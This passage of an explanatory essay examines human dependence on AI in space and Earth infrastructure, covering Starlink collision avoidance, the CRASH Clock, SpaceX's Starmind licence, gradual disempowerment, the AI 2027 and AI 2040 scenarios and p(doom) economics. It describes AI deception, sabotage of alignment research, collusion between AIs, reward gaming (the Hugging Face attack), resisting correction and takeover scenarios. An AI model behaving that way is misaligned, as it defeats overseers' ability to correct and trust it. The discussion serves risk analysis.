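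Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, found that people performed significantly worse when Daphne's diagnosis was uncertain. In those cases, they did better if Daphne gave numerical likelihoods and detailed reasons instead of a rough verbal rating. Such explanations help when they are honest, but a misaligned assistant could give equally detailed reasons for a false diagnosis.

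None of these Daphne results show what happens when a crew loses an assistant it has long relied on. Participants in the laboratory and in HERA worked both with and without Daphne, so they kept practising unaided. The 2.7 faults that people resolved without Daphne measure ordinary unaided performance, and people who had depended on it for years might do worse.

*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) describes a newer design meant to keep the crew involved. When a fault is unclear, the prototype sends a crew member or a robot to take a targeted measurement. It keeps observations separate from its conclusions, and the crew must authorise any response. A crew member who inspects a suspect pipe does not have to trust the controller's account of it, though a robot's report would be independent only if the controller could not alter it. The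 researchers have shown that the parts work together, but have not yet measured whether people diagnose faults better with the prototype.

### Why a settlement has more to lose

Simply keeping a person in charge of a capable AI may not work well. In one randomised trial in Sánchez's review, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. If a settlement's software were that much better than its technicians, letting them overrule it could lead to deaths in ordinary emergencies. Residents would then have a good reason to hand over more decisions, and each one would leave them with less practice to draw on if the software pursued the wrong goal.

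A small population makes it hard to keep enough experts in reserve. Covering the space station's 22 specialities in three shifts a day takes at least 66 people, even if nobody has a day off. A town of 100 could not spare that many, so it would have to leave most of the monitoring to software and train a few people to take over several systems each. If one of those few died or left, the town might lose its only expert on part of its life support.

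Having several people check the same diagnosis would help less than it seems, because people who trained together and look at the same screen are likely to make the same mistake. Four crew members who each had a 43% chance of accepting a wrong diagnosis, as in the life-support experiment, would all accept it about 3% of the time if they judged independently, but more often if they tended to make the same mistakes. At least one of them would need a separate source of information, which DART's collision-avoidance system lacked.

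Practising on a habitat's real life support system could also endanger residents, because they need air the whole time. A hospital, by contrast, can turn off its AI for the next colonoscopy. Residents could practise on a simulator, but it would prepare them only for faults its designers had thought to include.

Help from Earth would come too late for a sudden leak on Mars, but it could arrive in time for a slow problem. If a controller gradually neglected maintenance to raise its production score, specialists on Earth could study the records for weeks and send advice. Their advice would be a valuable safeguard as long as the records were accurate and the specialists had kept their own skills.

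### From short trials to decades

Short trials are good at identifying causes, because researchers can give one group an aid and another none, make the aid fail at a chosen moment and see who notices. Such trials can also show that a remedy, such as experience of an early failure, works within a session. They cannot measure how much skill remains after 20 years, because the longest session in the life-support experiments lasted only a few hours. Manzey and colleagues say that effects like these usually develop over months and years, and that their experiments may underestimate how hard it is to return to manual control. The Norwegian trial lasted from 2021 to 2025, but its doctors had learned their work before it began and practised it constantly.

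Over decades the causes could change. Operators of a very reliable controller would rarely experience the kind of failure that made the students more careful. If the controller made one wrong diagnosis in 10,000 and an operator saw one diagnosis a day, the average wait for a mistake would be about 27 years. Eventually the last resident who had run the system by hand would also retire. No trial has followed a community through that change.

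The long-run effect might also be milder than the experiments suggest. People who know that their lives depend on a skill may practise it harder than paid volunteers do, and AI tutors could help them. A settlement could check by testing the same residents every year without the software, starting before they come to depend on it. If the scores fell, it could restore manual practice while some residents could still teach the skill.

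## Dependence of infrastructure and institutions

A technician can often regain a lost skill through practice, but an industry built around an automated system may have no manual method to return to. Switching the system off could do more harm than the fault that worried its operators. Collision avoidance in low orbit is the best-measured example of this dependence in space.

### More than a thousand manoeuvres a day

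SpaceX (2026) told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses its satellites, that its older Starlink internet satellites moved to avoid possible collisions 65,137 times between December 2025 and May 2026, and its newer ones 142,015 times. Together, that is one manoeuvre every 76 seconds. Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, puts the total for the past year at more than 355,000.

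These numbers are high partly because SpaceX is cautious. Operators usually move a satellite when the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. SpaceX's limit is 3 in 10 million, about 330 times stricter. If every approach had only just crossed that limit, the 207,152 approaches together would have carried about a 6% chance of a collision. Many were probably riskier, but SpaceX does not report by how much, so the count alone is not enough to determine how many collisions the software prevented.

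People could still do this work by hand. If each manoeuvre took one person an hour to check and plan, the present fleet would need about 140 eight-hour shifts a day, which a large company could afford. A million satellites that moved as often as the newer Starlinks would need nearly 16,000 shifts a day.

SpaceX's satellite fleet failed to reduce collision risk as intended in 22 cases, none of which the company blames on its own software. Twelve came from inconsistent radar tracking, and five involved newly launched objects that nobody had yet screened properly. Two involved satellites whose operators supplied poor data or none. The other three occurred during an outage of Space-Track.org, the US military website where operators exchange information about orbits. Even a well-run automated fleet therefore depends on outside institutions for data on where other objects are.

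Other operators in turn depend on SpaceX to avoid collisions. Their satellites moved out of Starlink's way fewer than 20 times in the six months, excluding cases where the two sides had agreed to share the work. A fault in SpaceX's software could endanger satellites whose owners had no part in choosing that software.

### The CRASH Clock

*An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) estimates how soon a collision could follow if every satellite stopped manoeuvring and lost control of its orientation. The paper calls this estimate the CRASH Clock, short for Collision Realization And Significant Harm.

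The method treats satellites like molecules in a gas. Thiele and colleagues divided low orbit into shells one kilometre thick and used the public catalogue to count the objects in each. For *N* satellites spread evenly through a shell, with *n* of them per cubic kilometre, the expected number of dangerous approaches per second is

Γ = ½ *N n A v*.

Here *v* is the typical speed at which two satellites meet, and *A* is the area of a circle around each satellite that another must enter to count as dangerously close. The factor of one half avoids counting each pair twice.

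In June 2025 the busiest Starlink region, about 550 kilometres up and 30 kilometres thick, held roughly 3,600 satellites, or two in every ten million cubic kilometres. Satellites there pass each other at about 10 kilometres per second. If an approach within 10 metres counts as dangerous, each satellite sweeps through about 260 cubic kilometres a day and has a 5-in-100,000 daily chance of coming that close to another. Multiplying by 3,600, then halving because each approach involves two satellites, gives 0.09 dangerous approaches a day, or one every 11 days. When Thiele and colleagues added the other shells, old rocket bodies and tracked debris, the average time between dangerous approaches fell to 5.5 days.

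The table gives values from their latest revision and from the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page. The last column uses 1 − exp(−*t*/τ), where *t* is one day and τ is the clock's value.

| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance of a possible collision within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 2021 | 62 days | 1.6% |
| January 2023 | 11 days | 9% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
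| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

The clock has fallen so fast because the rate of dangerous approaches between satellites depends on both their number and how densely they are packed. Doubling the satellites in a shell quadruples the rate.

Outside experts found problems with the first version, which Gizmodo reported as 2.8 days, with 121 days for 2018. Thiele told The Brighter Side of News (*Researchers believe a satellite crash could happen in 5.5 days*) that the team had changed the figures in response. The result still depends heavily on how a dangerous approach is defined. The ten-metre limit is cautious because it is based on satellites almost 30 metres long that might be tumbling, and two satellites that pass at that distance may well not collide. With a limit of 4.8 metres, the figure for June 2025 rises from 5.5 days to 23. Both versions fell about 30-fold between 2018 and 2025, so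 the trend is much more reliable than any single value.

The formula assumes that satellites move at random, but operators arrange the satellites in a constellation to stay out of one another's way, and this order would take time to break down. Thiele and colleagues tested the assumption by simulating the real orbits without manoeuvres. Objects came within a kilometre of each other every 44 seconds, compared with every 36 seconds in the formula, so the assumption seems good enough for counting close approaches.

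The clock measures how long operators would have after losing control, not how likely they are to lose it. SpaceX reported no extended outage of its whole system in the latest six months. The closest event to a general loss of control was the solar storm of May 2024, when nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred within three days and their positions became hard to predict. No major collision followed. Spaceflight would continue after a major collision, but at higher risk, and Thiele and colleagues compare such a collision to a large oil spill. A runaway chain of collisions would take decades or centuries to develop.

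Suppose SpaceX discovered that its collision-avoidance software was pursuing a bad objective, such as saving fuel by leaving other operators' satellites in danger. Switching the software off everywhere would be reckless. The company would have to correct it while it ran, perhaps a few hundred satellites at a time, and would need a tested replacement ready before starting.

### What losing satellite navigation would cost

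*Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, estimates that losing GPS for 30 days would cost the US about $1 billion a day. The cost could be 50% higher during the spring planting season, because farmers steer their machinery by GPS. The US economy produced nearly $60 billion a day at the time, so outside the planting season the loss would have been serious but less than 2% of output.

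London Economics (2023) estimated for the British government that a seven-day outage would cost the United Kingdom £7.6 billion, with most of the loss attributed to road traffic, shipping and the emergency services. That is more per day than the US figure, although the British economy is much smaller. The estimates probably differ more because of what each study counted than because of how much each country depends on satellites.

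Backups limit the damage. Telephone networks keep precise clocks that can run for a time without a satellite signal, and airliners carry motion sensors and can use radio beacons on the ground. There are also several satellite systems, and when Europe's Galileo failed for most of a week in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their receivers also used GPS. But a severe solar storm could disrupt all the satellite systems at once. And when a system works well, its backup can look like a waste of money. The United States shut down Loran-C, a ground-based radio navigation network, in 2010, after GPS had taken over most of its work.

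Older methods survived on Earth because people had used them for decades before satellites arrived. A settlement whose first air system was automatic would have no older method to keep, so it would have to design and pay for a manual backup that had never been in ordinary use.

### Starmind and its rivals

An *orbital data centre* is a group of satellites that carry AI computing hardware and run on sunlight. On 25 November 2026 the FCC authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million of them under the name Starmind. According to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, the company must start by November 2033 and have a tenth of the fleet in orbit by 2035 and half by November 2038. It must also report twice a year how many satellites it has launched and removed. SpaceX has about 11,000 satellites in orbit today.

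Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres long, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026). An example layout in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) has 998,240 satellites at altitudes between 686 and 1,002 kilometres. About half would fly in single rings of more than 11,000 satellites each, or one every four kilometres. The satellites would communicate almost entirely by laser, with radio as a backup for commands. The FCC's notice of the application records a much larger ambition, to become a "Kardashev II" civilisation, one that can use the full power of its star. That would require something like the Dyson swarm in Armstrong and Sandberg's model.

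SpaceX has competitors. Newsweek cites Chinese state media on a plan for an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030, and also mentions a start-up called Orbital. Google announced in November 2025 that it would launch two test satellites by early 2027. The Chinese institute Zhejiang Lab put the first 12 satellites of a computing constellation into orbit in May 2025. Starlink satellites already manoeuvre regularly to avoid the lab's satellites. In the latest report, three of the ten objects they avoided most often belong to the lab and its partner.

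Maintenance is harder in orbit than on the ground. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions, most of them due to hardware, during 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. On Earth, a technician can replace a faulty part the same day. A satellite operator can carry spares, accept a gradual loss of computing power, replace whole satellites or send robots to repair them. SpaceX already retires Starlink satellites early if it expects them to fail. If Starmind satellites lasted five years, a full fleet would need about 550 replacements a day.

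At that rate, repair by robots might become cheaper than replacement. Robots have refuelled a satellite and assembled part of an antenna in orbit, but nobody has used them to maintain a fleet of computers. If robots took over repairs, the fleet would depend on AI for maintenance as well as steering, and people would have less reason to keep the skills and spare rockets needed to keep the fleet running without AI.

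### Switching off a million satellites

People can stop a data centre on Earth by cutting its electricity. Each Starmind satellite would generate its own electricity, so stopping its computers would require a command that the satellite receives and obeys. The command would also have to leave the flight controls running, because satellites that stopped steering could collide. If the roughly 250,000 satellites in the lowest band of SpaceX's layout stopped steering and their orbits became thoroughly mixed, the CRASH Clock formula would give a dangerous approach about every four minutes. This is an extreme case, since the satellites would start in an orderly pattern and might take a long time to lose it.

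SpaceX calls its rivals' warnings about crowding exaggerated, and calculates that Starmind would occupy only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometres. It gets this figure by adding up the volumes of one-kilometre-wide tubes around each orbital path. This is a fair measure of how much room the fleet needs while every satellite stays in its tube, but it does not apply after a loss of control, when the satellites would drift out.

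Dead satellites would also stay in orbit for a long time. SpaceX expects one Starlink satellite that failed at 462 kilometres to fall within ten months. Debris at 800 kilometres usually takes centuries, although large, light satellites would fall sooner. A safe shutdown would therefore have to stop the computing, keep steering the satellites, and then use their engines to bring them down, and each stage needs working software on board.

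SpaceX's operators could most directly order the fleet to stop. The US government could act through the company's licence, and is internationally responsible for the company's activities in space. Other countries would share the orbits but have no direct way to stop the fleet. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer, told Newsweek that domestic licensing alone should not settle decisions with global consequences.

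The size of the licence, the deadlines and the planned radio backup are documented. The idea that an AI model running on the satellites could take control of their flight is conjecture. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke from one company's computers into another's, so engineers have good reason to keep the computing and flight systems apart. But Starmind does not exist yet, and even a fleet that escaped control would depend on Earth for new satellites. Whoever controlled the factories and launch pads could withhold replacements and let the fleet wear out over some years.

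Even if it were technically possible to shut down a misaligned AI in space, the people with the authority to order it might be unwilling to accept the consequences. Hospitals, banks and armies could have come to depend on the AI's space-based computers, and the owners of those computers would be earning money from them.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their whole civilisation through many such decisions, without any AI system seizing power.

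The argument starts from the reasons institutions serve people. Some are formal, such as citizens voting, customers choosing what to buy, and shareholders appointing directors. Institutions also depend on people's cooperation. A company needs workers, so it has to offer wages and tolerable conditions. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. This dependence has given people influence even in countries where the law gave them very little.

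AI could remove institutions' needs for people one at a time. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper and better machines can undercut its competitors, which puts pressure on even reluctant employers to follow. Wages make up more than half of income in many rich countries. As that share falls, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. More of the economy can then consist of machines and businesses supplying one another.

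Culture has so far depended on human minds to create and pass on ideas, so an idea that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out. If AI systems write most of the stories, news and advice, and act as people's companions, ideas can spread because they suit those systems or the companies that run them. People would still take part in this culture, but its survival would no longer depend on them.

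The state could become independent of its citizens in much the same way. A government that taxes automated companies does not need a prosperous workforce. If machines staff its offices and police its streets, it does not need officials who might refuse an order or soldiers who might side with a crowd. Citizens may keep the vote, but they could no longer back it with the threat of strikes, tax revolts and mass disobedience.

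Kulveit and colleagues think the changes in different parts of society would reinforce one another, rather than each part correcting the others, as when voters regulate a harmful industry. Companies that earn most of the money can pay for political influence and persuasive media, and the resulting laws and opinions favour more automation. At some point people would no longer have enough influence anywhere to reverse the process.

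This could happen even if no individual AI system were misaligned and each did what its owner asked. The fault would lie in the goals companies and governments pursue once they can succeed without the public, and the result would be loss of control in the passive sense.

### Evidence from oil states

Countries that depend on oil revenue are the nearest historical parallel, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing their people. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over much longer periods, compared each with its own past, and did not find that resource dependence made them less democratic. The pattern Ross found may exist because poor, autocratic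 countries had little else to export.

Norway built strong institutions before it became rich from oil, and it stayed a democracy. This suggests that a government's financial independence does not determine whether a country stays democratic, and that it matters whether strong institutions come first. But oil states are imperfect evidence for or against the argument, because even the richest needs people to run its ministries, hospitals and army, so none shows what happens when a government does not need people at all.

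### A settlement that never needed its people

If machines built a space settlement before anyone arrived, people would never have held positions in its institutions, so AI would not have to displace them as it would on Earth, where institutions developed around people.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people on Mars, robots mine and refine metals, and a company on Earth sells the products. The sales pay for the town's imports, and an elected council oversees the control software. When the council uses the software to compare building more homes with building another refinery, it accurately forecasts that the refinery will bring in more money. Homes bring in nothing, because mining and refining require no work from residents. The council can choose the homes anyway, but each time it does, it has less to spend on spare parts than a rival settlement that chose the refinery.

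The residents would gain nothing by striking, since production would continue without them. Moving away would mean a long and expensive voyage. Their children would learn about the town from AI teachers, who would describe its choices in the software's terms, such as output and reserves. After a few decades, a councillor who proposed slowing the mines to make the town more pleasant might find that few voters saw a reason to do it.

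The founders could guard against this outcome by owning the mines jointly and writing into the town's charter that a fixed share of output goes to housing, whatever the software recommends. Many people would move to Mars because they wanted to build a society there, and would probably defend that purpose. A settlement that still needed chips or medicines from Earth would be fragile, but it would also have to listen to its suppliers. This would give people on Earth a way to correct it, though their influence would shrink as the town learned to make everything itself.

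### Would aligned AI protect people?

One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would have AI on their side. A capable adviser serving each resident's interests could explain how many homes would be lost to the refinery, check the council's claims against the records and help neighbours organise. People today lose many political contests because they lack time, information or coordination, and honest AI could supply all three. This weakens the argument considerably, as long as the advisers really do serve the people they advise and those people still have some power.

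Both conditions could fail. The company might own the advisers, or have much better ones for itself. Even an excellent adviser cannot make strikes effective again. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that people who discuss the problem tend to leave the hard part to someone else. Those working on technical alignment assume that institutions will settle whose interests AI serves, while those working on institutions assume that aligned AI will keep institutions accountable. The complaint is fair, but it does not rule out aligned AI and institutions supporting each other.

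*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The rate was higher when people discussed personal matters such as relationships, and it seemed to rise over time. Users gave conversations with potential for distortion better ratings than others, so a company that trained its model on user ratings could make the problem worse. The study measured the potential for harm within single conversations, so it is only indirect evidence about whether societies lose control.

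### Owners and voters

Economists and lawyers may object that legal rights give people real power. If people own the machines, they receive the profits, and if they elect the government, it can tax the machines and pay everyone an income. Retired people do little paid work and still get governments to protect their interests. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, in states that need those workers. Nobody knows how long a government would keep protecting a population in which almost no one was needed.

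People could also be much better off with a tiny share of a very large economy. If their share of income fell from 60% to 1% while the economy grew a thousandfold, their income would be nearly 17 times what it was. But this would not necessarily let them change the economy's course. If the town's residents were rich while its mines kept expanding towards a goal nobody wanted, they could redirect the mines only if their wealth bought them some control over them.

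Formal ownership also gives owners less control when they cannot understand what they own. A shareholder who overrules an AI manager that is nearly always right will usually lose money, and competitors who defer to theirs will grow faster. After years of this, the shareholder's approval may be a formality. Owners could resist by agreeing on common limits for AI managers, which is easier among a few companies under one government than among settlements on different planets.

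Human officials exercised formal power when they approved Starmind in 2026. SpaceX applied in January, rivals and astronomers objected, the public sent in many comments, and the officials attached conditions to their approval. The process took less than ten months, for a fleet about 90 times the size of the company's present one. The FCC's chairman presented the result as America leading the world into an "era of super intelligence". Competition with China may have favoured a quick approval, much as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, but there is no sign that officials had lost the ability to refuse.

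Their next opportunity to use that ability will come with the twice-yearly reports, which currently have to give the number of satellites. Regulators could also ask which services rely on the fleet, how long each could run without it, and when the operator last tested a shutdown. If the answers got worse from year to year, officials would know, while the fleet was still small enough to change, that their power to refuse was becoming harder to use.

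## Scenarios, economic models and expert forecasts

To judge whether officials could still redirect a fleet like Starmind once it is in orbit, a regulator needs some idea of how capable AI will be by then and what goals it will have. Nobody can measure either in advance, so the regulator has to rely on scenarios, economic models and expert forecasts.

A scenario tells a story step by step, and writing one tests whether the story is coherent. Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A* that a plan is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions if nobody has written it out this way. An economic model shows what follows from its assumptions, and a survey records what its respondents believe.

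### From one company's AI to a solar system without people

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive. The scenario has two endings.

"AI 2027" is a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI system named Agent-4. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of it do research at about 50 times human speed. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases. As a result, Agent-4 has learned to pursue success and AI progress, and it treats its makers' rules as an annoying constraint. Weaker models find signs that it is sabotaging alignment research. In the darker ending, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

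Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. In 2028 it manages industrial zones whose factories mainly build more factories, and by the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. China's AI is also misaligned, and the two systems strike a secret bargain. In 2029 they persuade both governments to replace them with a jointly designed system, which actually serves the two AIs. In mid-2030 the new system finds that people are in the way of its factories and kills them with biological weapons. By 2035 its robots have launched trillions of tonnes of planetary material into orbit around the Sun. This is a small amount compared with Armstrong and Sandberg's model, since three trillion tonnes is about a hundred-millionth of Mercury's mass.

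In *AI 2027*, people lose control on Earth years before the expansion into space begins. The scenario gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which they had a plausible chance of keeping it. But space affects how the AI behaves even before the expansion. Agent-5 delays an open coup because it would lose only a tiny fraction of the reachable universe by starting to colonise space a few years later, while it could lose everything if a coup failed. If that reasoning is sound, years of good behaviour are poor evidence about a system whose goals extend to space.

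The ending depends on four steps. Training must give hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 a lasting, shared aim, Agent-4 must pass its interests on to a successor, people must carry on despite the warning signs, and robots must make humans unnecessary before anyone intervenes. If each step had a 70% chance given the earlier ones, there would be a 24% chance of all four happening. The total risk could be higher, because other chains of events could lead to the same result.

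The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that copies of an AI would cooperate. But the agents involved were mainly trying to fool a scoring program, so the attack is better evidence of cooperation than of a lasting aim.

In the more hopeful ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link between Agent-4's copies and questions isolated copies. Their answers contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. But China's AI is still misaligned, and the American system gives it resources in deep space in exchange for cooperation. In both endings, therefore, a misaligned AI gets part of space.

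In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their scenario saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by one of the scenario's co-authors, credits the scenario with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. That is a real success, but the early chapters extend trends that were already visible. The later chapters depend on the goals a superhuman system would have, so the accuracy of the early ones is weak evidence that the later ones are right.

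### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

Much of the same team wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It mainly recommends what governments should do, then predicts what would follow. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but an agreement between the United States and China delays it by ten years.

The agreement, signed in 2029, has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. As Astral Codex Ten explains, only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors at the factories can track every new one. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors can trace many of the rest through customer records. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips then go to data centres that both countries may audit. All AI research becomes public, and either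 country could destroy the other's computing but would lose its own as a result.

The two governments jointly raise the limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as able as the best human experts, which guards can still confine to a secure building. Billions of copies work on alignment there for several years. Around 2040, once people are very sure that they have aligned AI, they give it the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons and keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon after.

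Waiting much longer would also be risky. Arms-control treaties seldom last many decades, and better chips would make cheating easier every year. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might also be able to build a dangerous AI with them after a little more than a decade. The plan therefore gives people more time for correction but still ends in a transfer of power that would be very hard to reverse, so somebody has to judge correctly before the transfer that the AI is safe.

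Even under this plan, the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A generous public dividend would support everyone else. This is close to the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which people are rich but nobody needs their labour.

### Objections to the plan

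*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the most detailed case against the plan. Its main objection is that the agreement has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after release, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents shout and threaten until one gives way. Countries that could cripple each other's economies would want to know how disputes would be settled before they signed. Unlike a nuclear launch, which radar can detect, a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts, and they might disagree about it.

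China might also see no need for the agreement, because it may not expect to fall behind. Inspectors would have physical access to nearly all AI computing, so governments could read almost anything people did with AI. A member of the AI 2040 team replied that even a loosely structured agreement would improve on the current race, that surveillance would probably be worse under most alternatives, and that the plan could allow much more private use. This comparison with the alternatives is reasonable, but the reply does not supply the missing procedure for resolving disputes.

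In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader pointed out that nobody can take back published research. If openness turned out to be a mistake, the plan would have no way to undo it.

The epilogue divides space among living people, who may sell their shares. Each share would be about one ten-billionth of the reachable universe, which is still many galaxies. Some readers doubt that religious or political fanatics should receive so much, and one asked what would stop them from ordering an obedient AI to keep them faithful forever. Defenders answer that the plan bans slavery and torture everywhere, and that agreements to tolerate one another have worked better than wars over belief.

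If people are allowed to sell their shares of space, poorer people might sell theirs to buy things on Earth. The distribution of wealth in the decade when AI takes off could then determine who permanently owns most of the universe. Governments could prevent this by forbidding sales, or by distributing only the nearest regions now and letting later generations decide what to do with the rest. The second option would also leave room to correct a bad first division.

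*On owning galaxies* argues that expecting property rights to survive superintelligence shows a lack of imagination. A title to a galaxy has value only if whoever controls the machines there respects it. The AI 2040 team suggests putting an enforcing AI aboard every interstellar probe, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. Under this proposal, property rights in space would depend on solving alignment first.

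### Pricing the risk of doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. *P(doom)* is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something about as bad. They calculate it from four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over the important decisions (*p*₂), that it is misaligned when it does so (*p*₃), and that an AI aligned at first will not accept correction later (*p*₄). Then

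p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

With invented values of 80%, 50%, 20% and 30%, the result is 17.6%. More than half of that comes from AI that was aligned when it took over, so the result can depend heavily on keeping correction possible.

In Growiec and Prettner's benchmark scenario, a benevolent AI takes over. It shares human goals, accepts correction, and lets the economy grow as fast as computing hardware, which they estimate at 20% to 30% a year. Without a takeover, slow human decisions limit growth to 1.75% a year.

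The paper then considers five ways a takeover could go badly for people. The AI may care about something unrelated to people and use all resources for that. Its objective may leave out something people need to live, such as oxygen or survivable air pressure, which a Mars habitat would have to provide artificially. The objective may also include something lethal, such as a new addictive drug. Growth may have side effects that slowly become deadly. The AI may also stop working, leaving people with machines they cannot run.

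One of their results is easy to reproduce. Suppose each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people discount future well-being at a rate ρ of 3% a year. If consumption starts at *c* and grows at rate *g*, total well-being is

*W* = ln(*c*)/ρ + *g*/ρ².

The published results imply that *c* is about 47,000, which makes the first term 359. Without a takeover, the second term is 19 and the total is 378. With a benevolent takeover and 30% growth, the second term is 333 and the total is 692. If the AI has a probability *p* of killing everyone at once, developing it is worth (1 − *p*) × 692, which is 623 at a 10% risk and 484 at 30%. At a 45% risk, the value falls to 378, the same as not developing the AI.

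Growiec and Prettner think it more realistic to assume that people care less and less about extra consumption, so that well-being approaches a ceiling. On that assumption, the acceptable risk drops from 45% to about one in 100,000. But this figure depends heavily on the starting level of consumption, which is set at 47,000. They suggest reading consumption as a multiple of subsistence, the amount people need to survive. Nobody lives on 47,000 times subsistence, and the number looks more like a yearly income in dollars. The table also shows the result for people who start at 50 times subsistence.

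| Starting consumption | Acceptable risk, no ceiling | Acceptable risk, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 47,000 | 45% | 0.001% |
| 50 | 68% | 1.1% |

Someone who starts at 47,000 is so close to the ceiling that extra growth is worth almost nothing to them. Starting at 50 raises the acceptable risk nearly a thousandfold, to 1.1%, which is still well below many experts' estimates of the danger.

A related result is more robust. With no ceiling, Growiec and Prettner find that people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Starting from 50, the figure is still 75%. Actual spending on AI safety is close to zero by comparison, so their conclusion that the world spends far too little does not depend on the exact number.

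In the model, a 3% discount rate makes well-being a thousand years from now count for about a ten-trillionth of well-being today, so a settlement's course over thousands of years has almost no effect on the result. With no ceiling, even a takeover that is certain to kill everyone after 43 years is preferable under the model if growth is 30% until then.

Growiec and Prettner also assume that very fast growth requires a takeover and that nobody can reverse one. In AI 2040, people keep control through a decade in which the economy doubles every year. If that is possible, Growiec and Prettner's model leaves out the best option, which is very fast growth with people still in control.

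### What experts say when asked

Published guesses at p(doom) by well-known researchers run from zero to nearly 100%. Surveys are more useful because they ask many people the same question. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). About 15% of the people they contacted replied, though different participants received different versions of the question about extinction.

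| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The last row is inconsistent with the other answers, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a disaster and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. The same survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.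 The two events should come close together.

The survey had a 15% response rate, and people who worry about AI may have been more or less likely to answer than others. It also predates the incidents and rapid progress of 2026, so current opinion could be quite different.

Skill at forecasting does not settle the matter either. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged. Growiec and Prettner found that forecasts on the site Metaculus in February 2025 gave an average 9% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes, with AI accounting for about eight percentage points. Forecasters there risk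 no points by predicting survival, because their forecasts would not be scored if they were wrong.

Some of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts. In Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. None of the extinction questions in these surveys mentions space, so the answers don't show whether experts think a settlement there would help people survive, or whether they think light delay would make AI harder to correct.

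### Reasons for doubt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They argue that inventing a capable system is quick but that organisations are slow to rearrange their work around it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They expect operators to give AI important decisions only after it has proved itself on lesser ones, which would leave time for audits and ordinary safety engineering.

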